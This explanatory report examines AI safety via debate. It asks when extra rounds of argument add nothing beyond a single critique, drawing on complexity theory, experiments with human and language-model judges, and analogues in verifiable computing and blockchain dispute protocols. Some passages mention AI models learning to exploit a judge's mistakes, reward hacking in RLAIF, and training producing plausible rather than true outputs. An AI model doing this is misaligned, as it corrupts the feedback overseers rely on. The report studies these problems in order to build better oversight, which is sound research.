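# When multi-round debate collapses into a single critique and when extra rounds help

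## What is a round of debate, and what would it mean for more rounds to add nothing?

Debate is a proposed method of supervising AI systems on questions whose answers the supervisors cannot find, or even check, by themselves. Two AI systems argue in front of a judge, either a person or a weaker AI, who then decides whether an answer is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Debate is part of scalable oversight, which is research on how to keep human feedback accurate as AI systems take on work that people have trouble evaluating.

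Two debaters see a question and each states an answer (the two answers may be the same). They then take turns making brief statements up to some limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, so neither debater gains by going easy on the other. Neither has to lie, because each chooses what to argue for. A debater can win by exposing one flaw in the opponent's case, however many other arguments that case contains.

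Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Where that holds, a model that trains by debating a copy of itself should become more honest, because its lies lose. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that could be true for some judges and kinds of question and false for others. The debates are mainly useful during training. Once trained, the model can answer questions without a debate. Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments with human players, told the podcaster Daniel Filan that a single transcript is evidence for the winning answer only if the loser raised all the relevant criticisms.

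### The holiday example

The verdict in a debate can depend on how many messages the judge hears. Irving and colleagues give the example of the question "Where should I go on vacation?" Alice answers Alaska, and the judge accepts this because there is no other proposal and no way to tell whether somewhere better exists. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge now sides with him. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, so the verdict returns to Alaska. Bob replies that an expedited passport service takes only two weeks, and the verdict returns to Bali.

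According to the 2018 paper, the debate can safely end after "Bali", the second message, if the judge can correctly rank any two destinations. If Alice names anything but the best place, Bob names a better one and wins, so her only winning move is to open with the best. The judge in the story cannot rank Alaska against Bali, because the ranking depends on facts about passports. Knowing only half of those facts would not help. A judge who knew that the passport was late, but had never heard of the expedited service, would choose Alaska with some confidence and be wrong. So the judge needs to know about the passport, the service, and anything else that would have decided the matter in a fifth or sixth message. However, people seldom know when they lack a relevant fact.

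For that reason, the stopping rule does not depend on whether the judge feels ready to decide. The debate ends when the debater whose turn it is resigns because they do not believe another statement would change the judge's mind. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, let their human judges decide when to stop, and some judges stopped too early. In 33% of the judges' mistakes, the judge had ended the session after a single round or immediately after switching sides, before the debaters could answer the judge's latest reasoning.

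The four messages leave out nearly everything one could say about holidays, including the beaches in Bali, the pleasant Alaskan summer, and Hawaii. All the possible points and counterpoints form a tree, and the debate is a single path through it, chosen by two opponents who each want to win. A debater who jumps to another branch loses. If Alice had said "Hawaii" in her second turn, Bob should have won at once, because Bali was already a sufficient reply to Alaska. Because a debate follows only one path, it can be much shorter than the full argument for its conclusion, but its result depends heavily on which path the debaters choose.

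### Counting messages

This report numbers the messages in a debate in order. The proposer gives and defends an answer, and the critic assesses or attacks it. Message 1 is the proposer's proposal, message 2 is the critic's critique, and every later message, from either side, is a rebuttal. In the holiday debate, "Bali" is the critique because naming a better destination is an objection to Alaska. A single-critique protocol goes to the verdict after message 2.

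Papers count rounds differently, so a figure like "three rounds" is unclear unless you know what counts as a round. Irving and colleagues use the word for a single message, so one debater answering "Alaska" and the other "Bali" makes a two-round debate, but they also use it for one complete play of the game. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used three rounds in which both debaters wrote at the same time, for a total of six messages. Michael and colleagues began with simultaneous openings, then had the debaters take turns. The formal game in *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) has k pairs of alternating messages.

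What an extra round adds depends on what each debater has read before speaking. When both debaters write their openings at the same time, each can attack the other's answer but not the other's argument, which neither has seen. A one-round debate therefore contains no critique of the opponent's argument, and going from one round to three adds both the first direct replies and the rebuttals to them. By contrast, in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the critic read the proposed answer before responding. The paper's "openings-only" debate, which omits all later speeches, is therefore a single-critique protocol, and comparing it with the full debate isolates the effect of the rebuttals.

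### What "adding nothing" means

Fix a judge and a set of questions. Let v(k) be the judge's accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, when the debate stops after k messages and both debaters play as well as possible, knowing where it will stop. Multi-round debate collapses into a single critique when

v(k) = v(2) for every k above 2.

The condition that the debaters know the length matters because it changes what they say. If Bob had only one message, he would not just say "Bali". He would add that an expedited passport takes two weeks, which would answer Alice's objection before she could raise it. Verdicts that flip during a long transcript are therefore weak evidence that v(4) exceeds v(2). Irving and colleagues suggest asking for the judge's opinion after each statement to see whether the debate is converging. That is a good check on whether a debate has run long enough, but the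 opinion after message 2 of a long debate is only a rough guide to v(2), because the critic wrote message 2 expecting to speak again.

Also, v(k) does not have to rise with k, because the last speaker's point goes unanswered. In the holiday debate as written, a judge who stops at message 2 or message 4 picks Bali, while a judge who stops at message 3 picks Alaska. When message limits are too tight for Bob to answer every objection in advance, a single rebuttal can make the verdict worse.

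Experiments also can't observe best play. They measure accuracy with the debaters available, who miss things. In 46% of the judges' mistakes in the human debates that Michael and colleagues collected, the debater with the right answer had overlooked an important argument or piece of evidence. If accuracy doesn't rise with more rounds, the critique may already have contained everything useful to the judge, or the debaters may have missed a decisive message 3.

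Collapse can happen separately in three places. One is the range of questions that debate can settle. To study this range, theorists assume the debaters have unlimited ability and look for problems on which the honest side can always force the right verdict, so that v(k) equals 1. In principle, longer debates can settle harder problems.

Another measure of what extra rounds add is the accuracy of a judge's verdicts on fixed answers. The experimenter keeps the proposed answers the same and compares the judge's accuracy with and without rebuttals in the transcript. Elasky and colleagues found no measurable difference on coding and logic puzzles. They limit this result to verdicts at test time and leave open whether rebuttals are useful in training.

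The last place where extra rounds might matter is training, where the judge's verdicts become rewards. The research group Arcadia Alignment stresses that the measure of success there is how often the trained proposer is right, not how often the judge is. The two rates can differ because training rewards a model for exploiting the judge's mistakes. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, cut debates from three turns to one and saw no significant change in judge accuracy, but added that the result might differ once models learn to use later rounds against their opponents' earlier claims. They also note that the theoretical guarantees apply only to debaters trained to convergence, whereas their own tests used prompted models without that training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*,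 trained debaters on mathematics problems. A rebuttal helped when they deliberately weakened the judge, but brought no advantage in preliminary runs with the standard judge. So even for one kind of task and one sense of "collapse", whether debate collapses can depend on the judge.

### Consultancy, the usual baseline

Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a baseline for measuring what debate contributes. A single expert argues unopposed for an answer, and the judge may ask questions. The consultant defends the right answer half the time and a wrong one otherwise. Consultants may write twice as much per turn as debaters, so that the judge has the same amount to read per round in both conditions. The design imitates a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train a model on people's ratings of its outputs. If the raters cannot tell true outputs from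 plausible ones, the model learns to produce plausible outputs, whether or not they are true.

Researchers still use consultancy. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran it for as many rounds as their debates. It is probably a weak baseline, as Kenton and colleagues conceded in 2024, because a consultant who must argue for a wrong answer half the time lowers the judge's accuracy. Some experimenters therefore use open consultancy, in which the consultant picks the answer. Elasky and colleagues have the proposer write its own solution and defend it without a critic.

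Both versions measure the value of having an opponent, but not the value of hearing from the opponent a second time. A six-message debate could beat consultancy by a wide margin with the whole margin coming from message 2, and only a comparison with the single-critique protocol would show this.

### The judge as a fast algorithm

Theorems about a human judge are hard to prove, so Irving and colleagues replace the human with an algorithm, H, that reads a statement and returns "true" or "false". H must run in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, n. For n = 100, an algorithm that takes n² steps finishes in 10,000 steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰. The debaters have no such limit. As in the real situation, the judge can manage small checks but not a vast search, and the debaters are far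 more capable than the judge.

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that such an algorithm can solve alone. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a short proof, or witness, that the algorithm can check. Suppose a traveller wants to know whether some route through forty cities costs less than a given sum. The number of possible orders has 48 digits, which is too many to try. But if a debater proposes a cheap enough route in message 1, the judge only has to add up the fares, and no critic is needed. A single route can't prove a "no", because it doesn't show that all the others cost too much. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) defines a class of problems in which both "yes" and "no" have proofs that the judge can check within a set time.

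Later theory also separates the human from the algorithm. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), human judgment is an oracle, a black box that answers yes or no to one particular question, and the judge is a procedure that queries the oracle as rarely as possible. It limits these queries because human time, according to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, is among the most expensive resources in oversight. But Irving and colleagues call their complexity results analogies, and they worry that real judges, unlike H, will favour whatever they already believe.

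### Four properties of the task

Argument depth is the number of times the debaters must split a claim before the judge can check a piece of it directly. A decomposition is a set of sub-claims together with a rule that derives the truth of the main claim from theirs, and tasks differ in whether the debaters can find a good one. Ease of checking has to be assessed separately for claims and objections, because a judge may be able to verify an answer but not tell a sound criticism of it from a false one. The original proposal depends on the balance between lying and exposing a lie, and which of the two is easier varies by task.

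## Which questions need more than one exchange in principle?

Complexity theory can make this question precise when the judge is an algorithm, H. Irving and colleagues classify problems by the number of messages an honest debater needs to force the right verdict. Two messages, a proposal and a critique, seem to let H judge problems well beyond those it can solve alone. Most complexity theorists believe that a third message extends the range again, and a fourth after that, but nobody has proved it.

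### One quantifier for each message

Take a yes-or-no question q. Alice argues for "yes", Bob argues for "no", and Alice speaks first. H must be able to read the messages, so their length can't exceed some fixed power of the length of q.

With no messages, the judge works out H(q) alone, which is enough for the problems in P. With one message, from Alice, the right answer is "yes" exactly when

∃x H(q, x).

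The symbol ∃ means "there is", so the formula means that some message x makes H accept. These problems make up NP, and they include deciding whether there is a cheap route through forty cities.

With two messages, the right answer is "yes" exactly when

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y).

The symbol ∀ means "for every". In words, there is a proposal x that H accepts whatever the critique y. This is the single-critique protocol, and the problems it settles form the class Σ₂P.

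Suppose a town wants to place its fire stations so that an engine can still reach every house within ten minutes after a flood closes any tenth of the roads. With 100 roads, there are about 17 trillion possible floods, too many for the judge to try. Alice names the sites, and Bob names one flood that he claims would leave a house more than ten minutes from an engine. The judge can quickly check this by deleting the flooded roads from the map and measuring the driving times. If Alice's sites are good, Bob's claim will be false whichever flood he names. If no good sites exist, there is a flood Bob can name to refute any choice she makes.

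Now let the town move some of its engines once it knows which roads are closed. The question becomes

∃x ∀y ∃z H(q, x, y, z).

There are sites x such that, for every flood y, there is a way z of moving the engines that keeps every house within reach. Alice needs a third message to give z because the right way to move the engines depends on the flood. In the holiday debate, Bob could have mentioned the expedited passport service before Alice raised the problem. Alice can't answer in advance here, because her first message would have to contain a plan for each of 17 trillion floods. So a rebuttal can add something in principle when the right reply depends on the critique and there are too many possible critiques to answer beforehand.

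Each message adds one quantifier to the formula. Alice's messages add ∃ because she needs only one message that works, and Bob's add ∀ because her case has to hold against everything he could say. Debates of n messages settle the questions in the class ΣₙP, and the classes for all fixed n together make up the polynomial hierarchy. "Fixed" means that the same n is enough for every question of that type, however large.

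A debate of a given length settles a narrower range of problems if the proposer chooses which answer to defend, as in the model in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026). In that model, the proposer must have a winning defence of the right answer, whether it is "yes" or "no". The debate therefore settles only problems that belong to both ΣₙP, the class for that length, and ΠₙP, whose formulas start with ∀ instead of ∃.

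Some questions need more messages as they get larger. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limit on turns. The player needs a move that leaves a winning response to every reply, and so on to the end of the game. Two debaters can argue about this by playing the game, and a novice can judge by checking that the moves follow the rules and counting the score.

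### Why long debates reach PSPACE

PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, with no limit on time. Irving and colleagues observe that debates can settle exactly these problems when the number of messages may grow in the same way.

Debate can't solve problems outside PSPACE because a computer with limited memory can work out who wins. It goes through the possible transcripts one at a time, storing only the current transcript and, for each turn, whether a winning message has turned up so far. This takes an enormous amount of time, but PSPACE limits only memory.

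A computer with 20 bits of memory illustrates why debate reaches all of PSPACE. Its memory has 2²⁰ possible states, about a million, so a computation that runs for more steps than that is repeating itself. Alice claims the computer will output "yes" after 2²⁰ steps, too many for the judge to follow. She states what the memory contains at the halfway point, and Bob says which half of the computation she has got wrong. She then states what the memory contains at the midpoint of that half, and Bob chooses again. After 20 halvings, they disagree about a single step, and the judge checks it.

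If Alice's original claim is false, at least one half is false whatever midpoint she invents, so Bob can always choose a false half. If the claim is true, she reports the real contents and Bob never finds an error. The debate takes 40 messages. Each additional bit of memory doubles the longest possible computation but adds only two messages.

Irving and colleagues conclude more generally that an argument can look irreducibly long, because each step follows from the last, and still be restructured as a shallow tree. A debater states the conclusion of the first half, and the opponent chooses which half to examine. Their proof that debate reaches PSPACE takes one step because it cites a textbook theorem that every PSPACE problem can be written as a formula of the form ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ and so on. The textbook proof of that theorem uses the same halving.

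Under this result, the theorist can choose a different H for each problem. In the computer example, H has to know how one step of that particular machine works. A human judge may lack the knowledge a problem requires, so the ladder gives the number of messages that would be enough for a suitable judge, and a particular person may need more.

### Counting primes

Irving and colleagues also use halving to count primes. There are six primes from 1 to 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but suppose Alice says there are seven. She has to split her total between the two halves of the range, and Bob picks the half where her count is wrong.

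| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice divides it | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 2 | 2 in 9–12, 1 in 13–16 | 9–12 |
| 9 to 12 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 9–10, 1 in 11–12 | 9–10 |
| 9 to 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 at 9, 0 at 10 | 9 |

Alice has now committed herself to the claim that 9 is prime. The judge sees that 9 is 3 × 3, so Alice loses. She could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but her halves have to add up to her total, so one of them is always wrong.

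This debate took eight messages, and the judge only had to check four sums and test one number. For the numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰), the debate would take 200 messages, while the fastest counting algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite would need roughly 2⁵⁰ steps (about 10¹⁵).

Suppose the debate about the larger range stopped after message 2. The judge would know that Alice and Bob disagree about half of the range, but would have to count the primes in it to find out who is right. Bob has no obvious way to write a better critique. If Alice's count is too high, he would have to show that a vast number of other integers are not prime. If it is too low, he would have to list more primes than she counted, which would be far too many to read.

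Nobody knows a fixed number of messages that settles exact counting in general, and there is strong reason to doubt that one exists. Counting the ways to assign 30 workers to 30 jobs they are qualified for, one worker per job, is an instance of computing the permanent, which is as hard as any counting problem whose items H can check one by one. In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains Toda's result that an algorithm with access to such counts could solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy. So if ten messages were always enough for exact counting, about ten could replace a debate of any fixed length. Counting primes may be easier. Nobody has shown that it is among the hardest counting problems, so a much shorter debate about primes could exist without that consequence.

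### Approximate counting

If a rough count will do, the debate can be very short. Michael Sipser and Larry Stockmeyer developed the method in the early 1980s.

Suppose a judge can check whether any given item belongs to a set, and Alice claims that the set has at most 512 members. She proposes ten labelling rules, each giving every item one of 1,024 labels, and claims that every member has a label to itself under at least one rule. To refute this second claim, Bob names one member and, for each rule, another member with the same label.

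If the set has at most 512 members, Alice can always find suitable rules. A random rule gives a particular member its own label more than half the time, so the chance that all ten rules fail for that member is below 1 in 1,024. With 512 members, the expected number of failures is less than one half, so some choice of ten rules has no failures. But if the set has more than 10,240 members, no choice can work, because ten rules provide only 10,240 labels in total.

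So a single critique is enough to tell a set of at most 512 members from one of more than 10,240. The debaters can reduce this factor of 20 by arguing about lists of 100 members instead of single members. A set of N members has N¹⁰⁰ such lists, so an error factor in the number of lists shrinks to its hundredth root when they convert back to the size of the set. Alice then needs about 900 rules, and the factor falls to about 1.08.

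This catches Alice if she understates the size of the set. If she overstates it, Bob proposes labelling rules to show that the set is smaller, and she tries to refute him with a clash in a third message. One rebuttal is therefore enough for an approximate count, whatever the size of the set, but counting the same set exactly may need a debate that gets longer as the question gets larger.

### Why random questions can come first and critiques cannot

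In one famous case, a long conversation between a judge and a single prover, with no opponent, does reduce to two messages. Babai, in *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction*, calls the prover Merlin, "the infinitely intelligent but never trusted magician", and the judge King Arthur. Arthur asks questions by tossing coins that Merlin can see, Merlin answers, and this repeats. Babai and Moran (1988) proved that any constant number of messages in such a game reduces to two, with Arthur sending all his random questions and Merlin then sending all his answers.

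The proof depends on letting Arthur ask first. Suppose Merlin would normally send a 100-bit message and Arthur would then test it with random questions. If Merlin's claim is false, each question exposes any given message at least half the time. If Arthur prepares 110 questions, the chance that a particular message survives them all is at most 1 in 2¹¹⁰. Merlin has 2¹⁰⁰ messages to choose from, so the chance that any of them survives is at most 1 in 2¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. Arthur can therefore publish the questions before Merlin writes anything, and Merlin will almost never find a message that passes for a false claim.

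Moving Arthur's later questions ahead of Merlin's earlier answers shortens the conversation, because neighbouring messages from the same side can then merge. Each move makes the messages longer, so the method works only for a fixed number of rounds. Games that can be shortened this way decide only problems in Π₂P, so they are no more powerful than a two-message debate in which Bob speaks first. If the number of questions can grow with the problem, Merlin alone can prove anything in PSPACE to Arthur. Fortnow (2026) states this theorem in *Open No More* in its usual form, IP = PSPACE, where IP stands for interactive proofs.

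Critiques can't move ahead of proposals in the same way. Arthur's questions work in advance because most of them would expose a false claim. In the fire-station debate, perhaps only one flood in 17 trillion defeats Alice's sites. A list of random floods would miss it, and Bob can't find it until he has seen the sites. If he had to speak first, the debate would be about a different question:

∀y ∃x H(q, x, y).

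This means that for every flood, some set of sites would be adequate. But the set could differ from flood to flood, so a town might still have no single set that is adequate for all of them.

If some cleverer method could always turn a formula that starts ∀∃ into one that starts ∃∀, the ladder would collapse. In the three-message formula ∃x ∀y ∃z, the method would rewrite the last two quantifiers as ∃ followed by ∀. Alice would then have two turns in a row, which she could combine into one, leaving a proposal and a critique. Repeating this would reduce any debate of fixed length to a single critique. Most theorists therefore doubt that such a method exists.

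### What remains unproved

The results about what debates can settle are theorems, but the claim that longer debates settle more is a conjecture, closely tied to whether P equals NP. If P = NP, the judge could work out alone whether Bob has a winning critique, so Bob's message would be unnecessary. The judge could then do the same for the message before it, and so on until no messages were left. This works for any fixed number of messages, but it may not work when the number grows with the length of the question, because each message removed makes the judge slower.

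A proof that any two levels of the polynomial hierarchy differ would also prove that P ≠ NP. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, December 3, 2026), Fortnow called P versus NP the biggest open problem in mathematics. Nobody has proved that PSPACE is larger than P either. Irving and colleagues write that counting problems form a strictly smaller class than PSPACE, but that is also a conjecture.

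Two recent results bear on these questions but do not answer them. In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI proved that VP ≠ VNP, which means that nobody can compute the permanent with polynomially many additions and multiplications. But H can do more than add and multiply, and as Fortnow points out, the theorem does not rule out a fast ordinary algorithm for the permanent.

A month earlier, OpenAI had refuted the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps for n variables and some fixed c above zero. 3-SAT is the standard NP problem of deciding whether some assignment makes a logical formula true. The new algorithm also counts the solutions. It still takes more than polynomial time, so it does not bring 3-SAT into P. Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that it gives nothing new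 for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

These results have barely changed expert opinion on P versus NP. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson's (2026) confidence that P ≠ NP fell from 97% to 95% after the October result, then rose to 96% after the November one. Aaronson thinks a proof could come at any time, while Fortnow does not expect to live to see one. Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not show that rebuttals let debate settle more questions, because every longer debate of fixed length could still reduce to a single critique.

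### From the ladder to real tasks

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, use the ladder to compare ways of training AI. They trained language models to criticise summaries, and in an appendix they describe critiques as a proof system. Training a model to imitate human solutions is on level 0, because people have to solve the task themselves. Training it on people's ratings of its answers is on level 1, because people have to find the flaws. On level 2, a critic looks for flaws and people only have to recognise a valid critique. The goal is then an answer with no critique that a person would accept, which matches the formula ∃x ∀y. On level 3, another model would criticise the critiques, and people would judge that criticism.

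The same authors roughly tested whether level 2 would provide a better training signal than level 1. They took pairs of summaries, one honest and one deliberately misleading, and compared two ways of telling them apart. The first used a model's direct estimate of whether a summary had a flaw. The second sampled many critiques, had a model rate their helpfulness, and treated a high rating for the best one as a sign of a flaw. The second method improved with more critiques but levelled off below the first. The authors concluded that a simple two-message debate would probably do worse than ordinary human feedback on this task.

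That is a reason not to read the ladder as a ranking of training methods, but it is weak evidence against the theory, because people can often find the flaws in a short summary without a critic's help. The authors also suspect that their rating model preferred nitpicks to serious objections. They suggest an experiment with a formal problem of the form ∃x ∀y, where it is easy to learn to recognise a good critique but hard to learn whether one exists.

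Lechner and colleagues have a more basic objection. The classes on the ladder describe the hardest instances of each problem, and they doubt that any AI will solve the hardest instances of NP problems, let alone PSPACE ones. If an AI seems to manage it, as AlphaFold seems to with protein structures, they think it has probably learned something about the instances found in nature. An AI's main advantage over people may therefore be its knowledge rather than its computing power. They add that even if a winning strategy exists, training may not find it. They describe cases in which debaters who do not know the judge's rule in advance can never learn the right answers by opposing each other, but can learn them after a fixed number of mistakes if they cooperate.

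Experience with NP problems supports the first part of this objection. In *AI and Intro Theory* (Computational Complexity, 2025), Fortnow says that current tools can solve or closely approximate many practical instances of problems that theorists class as intractable. Irving and colleagues never expected practical AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE either.

But the ladder is still useful for describing how questions are built. The fire-station question has the form ∃x ∀y whether the town has six roads or six thousand, because one bad flood can defeat a plan. The form shows which messages could matter and what each has to respond to, but not how hard they are to find or whether the judge needs them. In a town with six roads, the judge can try every flood and needs no critic. In a larger town, software that reliably finds the worst flood could replace the critic, and the judge could decide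 after message 1.

The hardest instances may still matter in that case, because Alice chooses the sites. Software that works on nearly every plan a town would normally draw up could fail on one she picked because its flaw is hard to find. The judge would then need Bob again, and Bob would have to be better than the software at finding the flood.

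## When does writing out the whole argument make one critique enough?

When two debaters settle a long computation by halving, Alice gives her account of it one midpoint at a time, and each midpoint takes a message. In a full write-out, she instead puts the whole account into message 1. Bob then names one faulty step in message 2, and the judge checks that step and decides. This turns a long debate into a single-critique protocol, provided that Alice can write that much and Bob can find the fault.

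Suppose a lamp is initially off, and a judge must decide whether it is on after a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries, each "flip" or "leave". A judge working alone would have to read the whole log, because changing any one entry changes the answer. Alice claims that the lamp ends up on, and writes 1,048,576 lines giving its state after each entry. Bob claims that it ends up off, and names one line he thinks is wrong. The judge checks that line against the line before it and the log entry between them. If the three are consistent, Alice wins. Otherwise Bob wins, for example if the earlier line is "off", the entry is "leave", and the line he named is "on".

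If the lamp ends up on, Alice can write a record with no errors, so Bob has none to point to. If it ends up off, at least one of her lines must be wrong, because if every line followed from the one before, the record would end in "off" and she would have conceded.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this works for any computation. They describe the computation as a circuit, a network of gates that each turn two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one gate. If the circuit has s gates, the judge reads at most log₂ s + 3 bits: log₂ s to learn which gate Bob named, and three for that gate's output and two inputs. For 2²⁰ gates, this comes to 23 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this technique cross-examination. Their formal game allows only one bit per message, so Alice needs over a million turns to record that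 many gates, but nothing Bob sends in the meantime matters, so the exchange is in effect one long message followed by one critique.

The same authors define the debate query complexity of a problem as the smallest total number of bits a judge must read from the question and transcript so that the honest debater can force the right verdict. For the lamp, the write-out is close to this minimum. A judge who chooses each bit based on the earlier ones reads one fixed place first, then one of two, then one of four, and so on. With 20 bits, the judge can reach at most 2²⁰ − 1 places across all possible debates, so at least one log entry could never affect the verdict. Since every entry affects the lamp, the judge needs at least 21 bits. A judge who tosses coins and may be wrong a third of the time still needs 17.

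Some problems may need much more reading than this, but proving it would be hard. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a proof that some problem in NP requires reading log₂ n + 6 bits would also show that it needs circuits of at least 8n gates. The best such bound they know of is about 5n.

### Trading rounds for length

With halving, the judge still reads 23 bits to settle the lamp question: Bob's 20 choices, the lamp's state before and after the one entry still in dispute, and the entry itself. But Alice writes 21 bits instead of a million, and the debate takes 40 messages instead of two.

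Some protocols fall between writing out the whole argument and debating it over many rounds. Alice could give the lamp's state at 1,023 evenly spaced points, let Bob pick one of the 1,024 stretches they mark off, and write out only that stretch.

| Pieces in each split | Messages | Alice writes | Bob writes | Judge reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2 | 1,048,576 bits | 20 bits | 23 bits |
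| 1,024 | 4 | 2,047 bits | 20 bits | 23 bits |
| 32 | 8 | 125 bits | 20 bits | 23 bits |
| 2 | 40 | 21 bits | 20 bits | 23 bits |

For T steps and r exchanges, Alice has to give about r × T^(1/r) snapshots. Nearly all the saving comes from the first few extra messages. Going from two messages to four saves her more than a million bits, while going from eight to 40 saves 104 bits.

People who outsource computing face this choice in practice. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure for a client who pays two untrusted companies to train the same AI model. If the results differ, the client can find the first step where the companies diverged and redo only that step to tell which company is wrong. Ran Canetti and colleagues had proposed this approach in 2013, using the full record for short computations and repeated halving for long ones.

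Verde uses an option from the middle of the table. Each company saves snapshots of the model at intervals and sends the client their hashes, short fingerprints that commit the company to the snapshots without revealing them. The client finds the first interval where the hashes stop matching, and the companies rerun it, saving snapshots at shorter intervals. Arun and colleagues found that sending fewer than 100 hashes all at once is more efficient than searching by repeated halving. For a model with 8 billion parameters, saving 20 snapshots at each level keeps the rerun below 6% of the original training and takes a few hundred gigabytes of storage. Saving 100 reduces the rerun to below 1.1% but takes a few terabytes.

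The procedure requires every step to have exactly one right result. Two honest companies with different chips can get different sums, because rounding can make (a + b) + c differ from a + (b + c), and the client would then blame one of them. Arun and colleagues wrote a software library that fixes the order of the additions to prevent this. Nothing similar exists for arguments in English. Two honest people who write out the same argument will differ in almost every line, so Bob has to show that Alice's line is wrong, not just different from his own.

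Blockchain developers have moved in both directions between single-round and multi-round disputes. An optimistic rollup is a service that processes transactions outside the Ethereum blockchain and posts the results there, where anyone can dispute them for a limited time. In a single-round dispute, Ethereum reruns the contested transaction, according to the guide *Optimistic Rollups* on Ethereum's website. This requires the rollup to publish a commitment to its state for every transaction and pay for the rerun. Many rollups have therefore switched to halving, which leaves Ethereum with one step to run. Optimism, one of the large rollups, started with single-round disputes and later proposed multi-round ones, according to ARDC, a research group for its competitor Arbitrum.

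Some newer rollups have gone back to a single critique. In BOB, the example Coutinho and Teixeira (2025) use in *The Interactive Fraud Proof Straw Man*, someone posts a claimed result every 12 hours, along with 3,600 intermediate states. Anyone can refute the claim with one compact cryptographic proof that one of the 3,600 transitions is wrong. Coutinho and Teixeira object that a rich attacker can post thousands of false claims, each with its fault in a different place and each needing its own refutation. If the only defender had a hundredth of the computing power needed to prove every transition, the rollup would slow to a hundredth of its speed. They argue that in the multi-round system Dave, delays grow only with the logarithm of the attacker's spending.

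They also argue that a single critique does not shorten the usual seven-day window for disputes, because the window's length depends on how long an attacker could keep a message off the blockchain. Their analysis appeared on the website of Cartesi, which develops Dave, so they are not neutral, but their point about multiple false claims follows directly from the design. Multiple false claims are less of a problem for an AI debate with one proposer, where Bob only has to find one fault.

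### A judge with little memory

The lamp's state is a single bit. Most computations have a larger state, and in a halving debate Alice has to give all of it at every midpoint. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, worked out what this costs. They consider a computation that takes T steps, uses S bits of memory, and can put questions to a human along the way. Their Theorem 5.1 gives a halving debate in which:

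- the honest debater needs O(T log T) time, whichever side that is;
- the judge needs O(S log T) time;
- the judge puts O(1) questions to a human.

O(X) means at most a fixed multiple of X, so an O(1) quantity does not grow with the computation. The honest debater does little more work than it takes to run the computation once. The judge looks at one S-bit snapshot for each of the log₂ T halvings, then checks a single step, asking a human at most one question.

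The debate is "doubly efficient" because both the judge and the honest debater work within limits. Under the 2018 guarantee, the honest debater might have had to follow a computation for exponentially many steps, but under Theorem 5.1 it wins in limited time even if the liar has unlimited time.

Suppose T is 2²⁰ and S is 1,000 bits. A full record of the memory at every step would contain over a billion bits, but in the halving debate the judge reads only about 20,000. The judge needs to store only three snapshots at a time, those at the two ends of the disputed stretch and the new midpoint, and can discard one after Bob chooses a half. If the computation uses a million bits of memory, most of this advantage disappears, because reading 20 snapshots of that size would take longer than running the million steps. The judge would still ask humans fewer questions.

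The full write-out avoids large snapshots because Alice records only what changes at each step, and the judge reads only the few bits that the disputed step depends on. In the 2023 paper's version, the judge's time is O(l log T), where l is the length of a question to the human, and does not depend on S. But the judge must be able to look up any line in a very long record and know that Alice has not altered it since Bob's critique. Verde uses hashes for this. Without a similar safeguard, halving is safer.

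### Where the rounds stay

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also describe a protocol in which the debaters alternate short messages. The amount the judge reads depends on the depth of the circuit, which is the number of gates on the longest path from the question to the answer. Suppose layers of AND gates and OR gates alternate, with an AND gate at the top, and Bob says the answer is 0. An AND gate outputs 0 only if one of its inputs is 0, so Bob points to an input he says is 0. That input comes from an OR gate. Alice says this gate outputs 1, so she points to one of its inputs that she says is 1. They continue down to one bit of the original question, and its value decides the debate. The judge reads one bit for each layer and then that final bit.

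The alternating protocol takes 20 one-bit messages and 21 bits of reading for a circuit with 20 layers above 1,048,576 inputs. A write-out of the same circuit takes two messages and 23 bits of reading. If the circuit has the same number of gates but 1,024 layers, the alternating protocol can take 1,025 bits of reading, while the write-out still takes 23. So for an argument short enough to write down, alternating messages save Alice a lot of writing but don't let the debaters settle any question that a write-out couldn't.

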